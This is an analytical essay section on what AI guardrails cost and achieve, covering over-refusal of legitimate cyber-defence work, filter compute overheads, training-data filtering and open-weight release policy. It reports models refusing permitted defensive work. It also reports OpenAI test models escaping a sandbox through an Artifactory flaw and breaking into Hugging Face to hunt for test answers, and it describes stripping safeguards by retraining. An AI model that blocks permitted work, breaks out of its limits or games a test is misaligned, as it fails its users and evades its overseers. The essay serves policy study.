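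An open release in April would also have given the model to every defender, including the many who were not Anthropic's partners. Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defense. But if Landolt and colleagues are right that equal access favors the side with fewer steps to complete, the defenders who gained access would not have made up for the attackers who did.

### What could settle it

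Researchers could test whether the delay helped defenders by having an open-weight model as strong as Mythos Preview attack important programs as they stood on April 7 and as they stood in late August. If it broke into many of the April versions and few of the August ones, the patching made a real difference. If it did about equally well against both, Lambert would be right that the delay had achieved little. The model's training data would have to exclude the fixes, because GLM-5.3 has already spotted planted flaws by recalling the original code.

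The flaws that nobody fixed in time could also help test whether fixing the others prevented attacks. Anthropic's ledger listed 2,096 flaws that it had reported but could not confirm as fixed. Anthropic knows what each one is, so investigators could check how many of those flaws attackers exploited after GLM-5.3 came out. If attackers exploited many, they would probably have exploited the repaired ones too, given the chance in April. If they exploited almost none, a shortage of flaws was not what held them back, and removing a few hundred more would have changed little. Anthropic could publish the count without naming any flaw that is still open.

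The dates on which Glasswing's partners fixed each flaw, and on which most of their users installed the fix, would be more informative than a comparison of attacks on partners with attacks on other companies. Partners could release those dates for flaws that no longer put anyone at risk. The comparison would be easier, but Anthropic picked organizations whose software matters most, so they attract more attackers than other companies and probably have better security teams.

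## What guardrails cost: money, computing and blocked defenders

Guardrails cost developers money, use computing power, and block some legitimate users from getting help they need. Developers publish little about what they spend. The harm to users is better documented, mainly in cybersecurity, where defenders often ask for the same things as attackers.

### What developers disclose

The most specific public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. Research driven by AI systems took 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

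Anthropic released the figures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The company wanted to help the public track the pace of AI development, and it chose computing partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs. The 6% is a poor guide to what Anthropic's guardrails cost, which the company wasn't trying to measure.

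The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research computing, not of its budget or of all its computing. It probably excludes the computing used by filters that check customers' requests, because those run while the model is serving customers. It also doesn't separate work against misuse from other safety work, which presumably includes research on models that misbehave without anyone asking them to. The waste argument doesn't apply to that research. The estimate covers a single week, which ended four days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, so preparations for the launch may have made that week unusual.

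Outsiders know even less about how much money guardrails cost. Epoch AI has divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. None of these categories isolates safety, and Epoch could not separate Anthropic's staff costs either. In December 2025 Anthropic reportedly expected to lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion. Guardrails would cost about $97 million a year at 1% of that total and $485 million at 5%, and Anthropic has published nothing that shows which is closer.

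Publications are a rough stand-in for the missing budgets. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used an AI model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of Anthropic's publications about safety was falling. But a paper by two people counts as much as a project that occupied fifty, and the engineers who maintain filters or investigate suspicious accounts may publish nothing.

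Some researchers want developers to report how they use their computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, with safety research as a separate category. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further with a hypothetical example that lists the filters separately, at 4% of all computing. A real report in that form would show how much computing the filters use, but not the staff costs.

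Such reports would need common definitions. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a related problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, which tries to define the work that makes models more capable. They expect companies to relabel some of this work if a rule limits it, so they would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. A company that wants to look responsible has a similar reason to label too much of its work as safety.

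### The price of a filter

The computing needed to run filters is clearer, because Anthropic has published figures for two generations of the same design. Its constitutional classifiers are filters meant to block help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. Anthropic writes a plain-language list, which it calls a constitution, of what the filters should allow and block. A model then generates many examples of each, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. In tests Anthropic published in early 2025, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

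The successor, from January 2026, needs much less computing because it examines only suspicious exchanges closely. A very light check monitors the model's internal signals during every exchange. If it flags an exchange, a larger filter checks the question and answer together. A false alarm from the light check uses some extra computing, but the user still gets an answer unless the larger filter also flags the exchange. Anthropic put the added computing at about 1% and the refusal of harmless requests at 0.05%, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

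Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on answering customers. The 2025 filters would add $237 million to the bill if they checked everything, and the 2026 filters about $10 million. In the example from Larsen and Dean, filters use about a fifth as much computing as serving customers, which is close to the 2025 overhead and far above the 2026 one. Anthropic's percentages leave out the cost of paying people to design the filters, try to break them and update them.

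An average block rate of 0.05% can also include a much higher rate for a few people. If one request in a thousand came from scientists doing legitimate work on dangerous pathogens, and the filter blocked half of those requests and no others, the overall rate would be 0.05%. Leaving dangerous biology out of training would avoid the filter's running costs, but it might leave the same scientists with a model with less knowledge of their field.

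Filters against hacking probably interfere with legitimate work more often than filters against weapons do, because ordinary programming resembles hacking much more than office work resembles building weapons. Anthropic has tried to narrow its hacking filters, and expected those on Claude Opus 5 to intervene 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5. The Opus 5 filters let users search source code for flaws, but restrict writing exploits and penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Flagged requests can go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. The 85% figure covers all interventions, not just mistaken ones, so it doesn't show how many defenders the filters still block.

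### Students defending a network

Õunapuu was one customer annoyed that Claude's guardrails stopped him, an engineer, from working on a flaw in his own product. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often guardrails block legitimate defensive work. The researchers, from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, used 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. The students had permission for everything they were doing.

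The researchers' software looked for typical phrases in the answers and counted three things as refusals: a flat no, a polite deflection, and advice too general to act on. By that broad definition, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
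| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| User claims authorization | 21.8% |
| No such claim | 11.6% |

Students who said they were on the defending team or in an official competition were refused more often than students who gave no explanation. This may be because students explained themselves mainly when a request looked risky. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the claim of authorization from requests while keeping the task the same. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have caused many of the refusals. However, some of the drop could be chance if they reran only requests that a model had already refused, because models sometimes answer on a second attempt.

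In the study, models refused 50% of requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorization, but this is weak evidence because the rate appears to be based on only about ten requests. The other published rates imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack vocabulary, and that about ten of those also claimed authorization.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive or resemble the false claims people use to trick models. The attackers in the Talos logs made such claims, so some distrust of them is reasonable. But in Tech Against Terrorism's test, claiming to do research made models much more likely to comply. The two results are compatible because the claims were compared with different things. The terrorism test compared the research claim with an openly harmful purpose, and almost any other reason would seem more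 acceptable than that. Most of the students who made no claim, however, gave no reason to suspect them.

The models' refusals depended on more than forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.57 when its only input was whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization, and 0.83 when it used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning. The models seem to have learned to treat a broad subject area as suspicious, and much of a defender's work falls inside it. Rewording a refused request may therefore help less than a user would hope.

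All three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't show how often current models refuse. Students could also rephrase a question or do the task by hand, so a 12% refusal rate didn't leave 12% of the work undone. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders, which they say cannot rephrase or retry and might report a task as complete when the model had refused part of it. Saying that automated defenders cannot retry is too strong as a general claim, because a developer can program an agent to try again or call another model, although someone has to think of this before an attack.

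### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to do it during an attack that began on July 9, 2026, inside a test at OpenAI called ExploitGym, in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) says it had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters that normally guard against hacking, to measure the most they could do.

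The test machines had no direct connection to the internet and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary program, Artifactory. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went looking for them. A malicious dataset ran code on a Hugging Face machine that processes datasets. The models then collected credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend, even though most of their 17,600 actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

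Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. The company then had a log of more than 17,000 events and did not know who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models, but the work required sending large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

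Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. AI helped it finish the analysis in hours, and it says such work would usually take days. The students' models had never refused to read logs, but this log was full of working attack code. The name of a task therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a guardrail will block it.

The incident is good evidence that in mid-2026 the guardrails on leading models could block a reputable company doing urgent, legitimate work. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, thinks it helped make the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face was also lucky with the timing, since GLM-5.2 had become available less than four weeks before the attack began.

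The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence that the guardrails helped the attacker. The attack ended on Monday, July 13, and on Thursday Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The refusals therefore probably hindered the investigation more than the effort to stop the attack. Cisco Talos says the change of model delayed the response, but Hugging Face does not mention a delay in its disclosure.

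The damage came from a developer's own models, with their guardrails turned down for a test, not from an unguarded model that someone had downloaded. Hugging Face didn't know this when it wrote its disclosure, which described an attacker bound by no usage policy and staff who were constrained by one. Even so, the company said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its complaint to the providers.

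### The safety penalty

David Bianco of Cisco Talos says most security teams can't afford to build or run a leading model, so they rent one from a handful of providers. When the model refuses to unscramble malicious software or explain how an exploit works, an analyst has to do the job by hand. Bianco calls this lost time the safety penalty and says attackers don't face it.

He accepts that the penalty used to be worth accepting, because leading closed models were so much better than the alternatives at reasoning and writing code. He thinks that has changed because open-weight models have made up most of the difference, while the newest closed models, such as Fable, combine greater hacking skill with tighter guardrails. He wants security teams to track how often their models refuse and have a fallback ready, or to use a model that doesn't refuse. He calls the goal operational sovereignty,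 meaning that the defender has the final say over what its AI may do.

Guardrails do hinder attackers, though probably less than they hinder defenders who have to follow their employer's rules about which software they may use. Bianco's colleagues found that guardrails delayed some attackers, and ReliaQuest found that they pushed criminals towards weaker models. Bianco says that state-backed groups banned from the leading services moved their research to private models, but Anthropic was still finding such groups on Claude in 2026.

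Bianco's argument is also hard to reconcile with the waste argument, although the same people often make both. If free models are nearly as good as Claude for an attacker, they should be nearly as good for a defender, and a refusal should do a defender little harm. Hugging Face's experience fits this, since GLM-5.2 did the job well. Guardrails put defenders at a disadvantage only if defenders find it harder than attackers do to switch to another model.

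The formula for harm averted also gives the average share of help that a blocked user loses, 1 − *s* × *r*, whether they are attacking or defending. Suppose that 90% of blocked attackers switch to another tool (*s* = 0.9) but only 50% of blocked defenders do (*s* = 0.5), and that the other tool is 90% as useful to both (*r* = 0.9). Blocked attackers then lose 19% of the help they wanted, and blocked defenders lose 55%. Such a guardrail could still be worth having if it blocked far more attackers than defenders, or if the attackers would have done a great deal of damage with the missing 19%.

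Commey finds a similar condition for models that a developer withholds altogether. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. His baseline assumes that attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders 1.43.

 

These numbers are Commey's assumptions, but a gap in that direction is plausible because a criminal can install a model on a hijacked server within hours, while a hospital's security team may first need a budget, legal advice and permission to use a Chinese model.

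Andrew Ng's letter about the incident, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, goes further than Bianco's argument. Ng points out that a closed model carried out the attack, that other closed models failed to help with the defence, and that an open one succeeded. He compares a language model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mainly on who holds it, and he would rather encourage responsible use than try to make the tool safe. He also accuses closed developers of stoking fear about open models to win regulation that would hold back their competitors.

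The comparison with a hammer leaves out that a company hosting a model can see what people ask it to do and can close their accounts, while a shop that sells hammers never sees what its customers hit. Holding users responsible requires a record of what they did, and a downloaded model doesn't provide one. Commercial motives may well shape what closed developers say about open models, as Ng suspects, but those motives aren't evidence of how many attackers or defenders their guardrails block.

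### Access for verified defenders

Developers mainly respond to the safety penalty by relaxing guardrails for people they have checked. OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted organizations, and Z.ai said it would reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. These schemes address the problem the students ran into, which is that a model can't tell whether a claim of authorization is true. A company can check who owns an account and apply different filters to it. Campbell and colleagues argue that authorization in real security work is explicit and open to audit, so models should be able to take it into account.

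Defenders have to pass the checks before an attack. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it had brought Hugging Face into its scheme, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days after the attack ended. That was fairly quick, but OpenAI's own models had caused the break-in, and a company whose break-in didn't involve OpenAI might wait longer. The attack lasted about four days, so a defender who applies after discovering an intrusion could easily still be waiting for access when the urgent work is over.

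Approval from one company also doesn't lift the restrictions on another company's models. Anthropic's models refused Hugging Face's requests, and approval from OpenAI would not have changed that. A security team that uses models from several developers may need approval from each, unless the developers agree to recognize each other's checks.

Reaching all the defenders who need access is harder. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organizations, chosen largely because many others depend on their software. That is a sensible way to protect many people through a few defenders, but it doesn't help a small company investigating a break-in on its own network. OpenAI encourages other defenders to apply, but doesn't say in its account of the incident how many it has accepted or how long they waited. Students, small firms and volunteers who maintain open-source software are probably the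 least likely to have paperwork that proves what they do.

Making the checks easier would bring in more of these people, but also more impostors. The operator of the virologists' platform was banned from Claude but returned within days under new identities, and other attackers used stolen keys. A stolen key to a verified account would be worth more than a key to an ordinary account, because the thief would also get the relaxed guardrails. Developers can reduce this risk by watching verified accounts more closely, or by limiting each one to the kinds of work its owner has described, but both measures bring back some of the obstacles the schemes are meant to remove.

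Even with verified access, a defender has to send its data to the model's provider. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems, so the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left them. It counted this as a second benefit of the switch. It advises other defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. That would be good advice for analyzing a log full of live passwords even if Claude had answered every question.

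## How one developer's safeguards change what others do

The choices of leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI affect how dangerous downloadable models are. People who argue that guardrails are wasted overlook this influence when they treat unguarded models as fixed. If researchers publish a safeguard that survives in an open-weight model, other developers can copy it, and an attacker who switches to their models gets less help. That lowers *r*, the usefulness of the substitute in the formula for harm averted. One developer's carelessness can also make other models more dangerous, if rivals treat it as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

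### Filtering the training data

Most safeguards do little once anyone can download a model's weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that fewer than 100 training examples can undo attempts to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. It is harder to teach a model dangerous knowledge that it never had.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on the same data with dangerous biology filtered out.

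The filter used a list of terms that an AI model had drawn from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the training documents passed without further review because they contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. For the last stage of training, a milder version sent the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

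The researchers tested the models' knowledge with about a thousand questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They first had to remove some questions from the standard set, because a person could score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer. In the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

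The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about sensitive biology. The models largely resisted this training, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best earlier defences, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

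| What the attacker does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model directly | Protects | Protects |
| Retrains it on sensitive biology | Protects for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Retrains it on ordinary Wikipedia text | Protects | Soon fails |
| Gives it a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Protects |
| Retrains it and gives it the passage | Fails | Fails |

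Models with both defences also failed the last test. This matters because a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. But a beginner might find the right paper and still need a model to explain it.

The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $100. An attacker who can afford that can also afford to train for much longer, so 10,000 steps is not much protection in itself. O'Brien and colleagues think the training material would be the real obstacle. Their material came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

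The tests used only multiple-choice questions and small models, which were weaker than other open models of their size. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. It would do little to prevent fraudulent emails, because writing them takes no rare knowledge.

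The team published its code and models, and makers of open-weight models have noticed the work. Z.ai wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework describes filtering as one of the most durable defences and acknowledges comments from Stephen Casper, who led the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. The weak guardrails on GLM-5.3 suggest that Z.ai's products lag behind its advice.

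### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied the idea to a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During training, the company saw the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rise steadily. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks. The company said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

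Moonshot measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

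| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, from July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

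The effect was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably for two reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so Moonshot was only limiting further progress. Hacking also draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep because customers pay for it. A biology filter can remove a small, fairly separate body of facts, but any model trained to program very well will also learn things useful for writing exploits.

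Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released. Someone with good security exercises and enough computing power could try to train the missing skill back in, and the 90.5% score gives some idea of how well that might work.

Guardrails on closed models may have limited an open model's hacking ability more directly. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would have taught Kimi little about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. NIST reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step hacking test on a simulated network, while the best American models reached 28.5.

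This is a guess based on an allegation. If it is right, Claude's guardrails made a downloadable model less useful to attackers, a benefit that the waste argument leaves out. Any such benefit was short-lived, because three months later Moonshot had a model that scored more than twice as high.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI mostly sells closed models, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what it can do once somebody has removed the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but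 who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it material from experts, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles like those used in security competitions.

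The biology training helped considerably, though partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four in-house tests, by one point. The hacking training achieved little, and without hints the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice real help in making a known threat.

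The study also shows the limits of partial filtering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused a filter from an earlier closed model and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Halving how often a fact appears in the training data evidently doesn't stop a model from learning it.

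Hostile retraining estimates the danger better than counting refusals, but the estimate can still be too low. Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown flaws to train on and used fairly simple tools. An attacker may have better tools in two years, when OpenAI will not be able to take the weights back. Z.ai and Concordia now recommend such tests in their framework before developers release any frontier model's weights, so the method has spread, at least as a recommendation.

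### When each developer points to the others

Safety policies can also allow one developer's weak safeguards to weaken another's. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI says it may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

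Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

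These clauses rest on a milder form of the waste argument, and it fails in the same way for casual misusers, such as the people who gave up when Grok became less convenient. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore be hard to meet for any misuse that tempts casual users, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

Open-weight developers, in turn, compare their models with closed ones. Moonshot defended the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by arguing that it was less capable at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months, according to Maier. Z.ai and Concordia recommend the most intensive checks for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones, and lighter checks for one well below them. An unchanged model can therefore qualify for lighter checks just because Anthropic or OpenAI has released a stronger one. But their framework also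 calls for suspending any release that crosses certain absolute limits.

Together, these policies could weaken safeguards step by step, even if each company is right that its own step adds little risk. A closed developer releases a powerful model with guardrails. An open-weight developer then publishes one that is almost as powerful, arguing that it adds little risk beyond that of existing models. The closed developer can now cite the open model as a reason to relax its guardrails, and the next round starts from there.

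The trouble is that every release raises the baseline against which marginal risk is measured. On Moonshot's test, a new open-weight model that solved 87% of the tasks would score barely a point higher than DeepSeek's existing model, but more than 50 points higher than Kimi K3. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem when they defended the release of gpt-oss as adding little risk. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

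The baseline also shouldn't include closed models with good guardrails as if attackers already had them. If an open-weight model matches Claude Mythos, which only vetted organizations can use, it adds nothing to Moonshot's "absolute frontier", but it may add a great deal to what an ordinary criminal can do. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, because it assumed attackers could trick the public version or split a harmful request into innocent parts. That assumption becomes less reasonable as guardrails on closed models improve.

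### The lowest wall

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem in 1983, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined a low, circular island divided into slices like a cake. Each islander owns one slice and decides how high to build the sea wall along its edge. A flood comes in wherever the wall is lowest and covers the whole island, so everyone's protection equals the height of the lowest section:

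**protection = min(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ)**

Here *w*₁ is the height of the first islander's wall, and so on for all *n* islanders. If three walls are 8, 5 and 2 feet high, everyone is safe from a 2-foot flood. Raising the 2-foot wall to 4 feet protects everyone from two more feet of water, but raising the 8-foot wall to 10 feet adds no protection.

In the waste argument, guardrails work this way, with determined attackers as the water. Moonshot's scores show how this might work for an attacker who downloads whichever of the two new models scores higher. Without the removal, that would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. After the removal it was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%, so Moonshot's decision lowered the best score available to the attacker by 4.8 points. The rest of the cut, from 85.7% to 81%, made no difference to this attacker, and neither would cutting the score to zero. If DeepSeek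 also brought its model down to 81%, Moonshot's whole cut would affect the attacker. These are one company's results on one test, so a gap of a few points may not be real, but the logic would be the same with better numbers.

A developer's guardrails therefore help when its model would otherwise be the attacker's best choice. The leading closed developers are in that position as long as they stay ahead. A rival that can't yet build an equally capable model is no more useful to attackers than one with perfect guardrails, so until rivals catch up, the leader's guardrails determine who can use the new ability. After that, the leader's guardrails add little against attackers who switch freely, unless those rivals have good ones too.

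Many casual misusers give up when a model refuses them, even if an unguarded one is easy to find, so each company's guardrails protect some people whatever other companies do. For the harm casual misusers cause, overall protection is closer to the sum of all companies' efforts than to the level of the weakest.

Hirshleifer expected less free riding among his islanders than with most shared benefits, because anyone who builds too low a wall floods their own house too and so has good reason to match their neighbours. AI developers have less reason to match each other's safeguards. A company that publishes a powerful model without guardrails gains users and prestige, while the harm falls mostly on strangers. It may also be hard to tell how strong a competitor's safeguards are until its model is released.

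He contrasted the sea wall with missile defence, where one battery that hits the incoming missile protects everybody, even if the others miss. Safety research is partly like missile defence, because once one laboratory finds a good way of filtering training data, everyone can use it. But the method won't protect people from determined attackers until the least careful capable developer adopts it. A leading company might therefore do more good by making safeguards cheap for its competitors than by perfecting its own, just as a rich islander might pay for a neighbour's wall.

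O'Brien and colleagues reported in August 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how, or how well the filtering worked.

### Rules for everyone, and the foreign release

If the least guarded developer sets the level of protection for everyone, the obvious remedy is a minimum standard. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can openly release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. They want common standards under which developers may open a model only after showing that they can manage its risks. They cite Meta, which had a safety framework but openly released its most advanced models without a public assessment against it.

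Common rules would also change developers' incentives. A developer that filters its data or tests its model under hostile retraining pays for work that its competitors can skip. If all of them had to do it, no developer would lose customers to less careful competitors or be able to use them as an excuse. The rules could require what Moonshot and OpenAI have already done voluntarily, such as publishing scores with and without the dangerous training data.

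Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that no country can contain open-weight models alone. Digital files cross borders easily, and DeepSeek built a leading model in January 2025 despite American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards services and computers that nobody monitors. His evidence comes largely from the chip restrictions, including a smuggling network that moved Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million in about eight months.

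A chip ban can still have some effect even if some chips are smuggled. But smugglers have to keep moving chips, while a single leaked copy of a model's weights can be copied around the world, so Gomes's point is stronger for models than for the chips he cites. American or European rules on publishing weights would not have stopped Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing theirs. Such rules could still restrict companies that sell access to a Chinese model in America or Europe, but not someone who has already downloaded it.

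Gomes also finds a gap in European law. The EU places its heaviest duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Removing a model's guardrails takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who strips a model and shares the result can fall outside the rules for developers. Retraining can also weaken the guardrails on closed models. Gomes cites an experiment that did this to an OpenAI model with ten examples and less than $0.20, through a service that let customers retrain it. He would prefer controls built into chips, which could record large training runs or limit unapproved ones. An international body somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear sites would oversee them. Replacing the chips already in use would take years, and the new controls might also miss small retraining jobs.

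The objection about foreign releases is a good argument against relying on one country's rules, but it also supports an agreement that includes China, where the strongest open-weight models now come from. Chinese officials share some of these worries. AsiaOne reported that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. It is not yet clear how a final version would treat general-purpose models such as Kimi, which can do both because they are good at programming.

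An agreement would be easier to keep while few companies can build the models it covers. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable developer has a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model without effective safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so is about 73% with three developers (0.9³) and about 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰). As training a model of a given ability gets cheaper, more companies can do it, and any fixed minimum becomes harder to enforce. Even a successful agreement would therefore probably only delay the arrival of unguarded models at each level of ability.

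## Defences that work whichever model the attacker uses

If rules and guardrails can only delay unguarded models, some of the money might do more good protecting the people and systems attackers target. Once a company fixes a flaw in its server, nobody can use that flaw to break in, whether their model is Claude or a stripped copy of GLM-5.3. A bank that holds an unusual payment for a day protects its customer from a scam no matter which model wrote the message. These defences lower *h* in the formula for harm averted, and they also work against people who go straight to an unguarded model.

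### The case for resilience first

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued for this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more and more people could build a dangerous one, and a government trying to stop them all would need increasingly intrusive controls. Toner would rather build defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when almost anyone can have one. The buffer starts when the capability lag does but lasts longer, because the first open-weight model to catch up may still be expensive to run. The plan still includes guardrails, because without them the buffer would end the day the first model came out.

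In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what models can do. If they are right, helping a hospital install software updates faster may protect it better than delaying an attacker's access to a model by a few months. The neglect of resilience is a weaker argument for investing in it, because it may mean either that inexpensive improvements remain unfunded or that the work is hard and earlier attempts failed.

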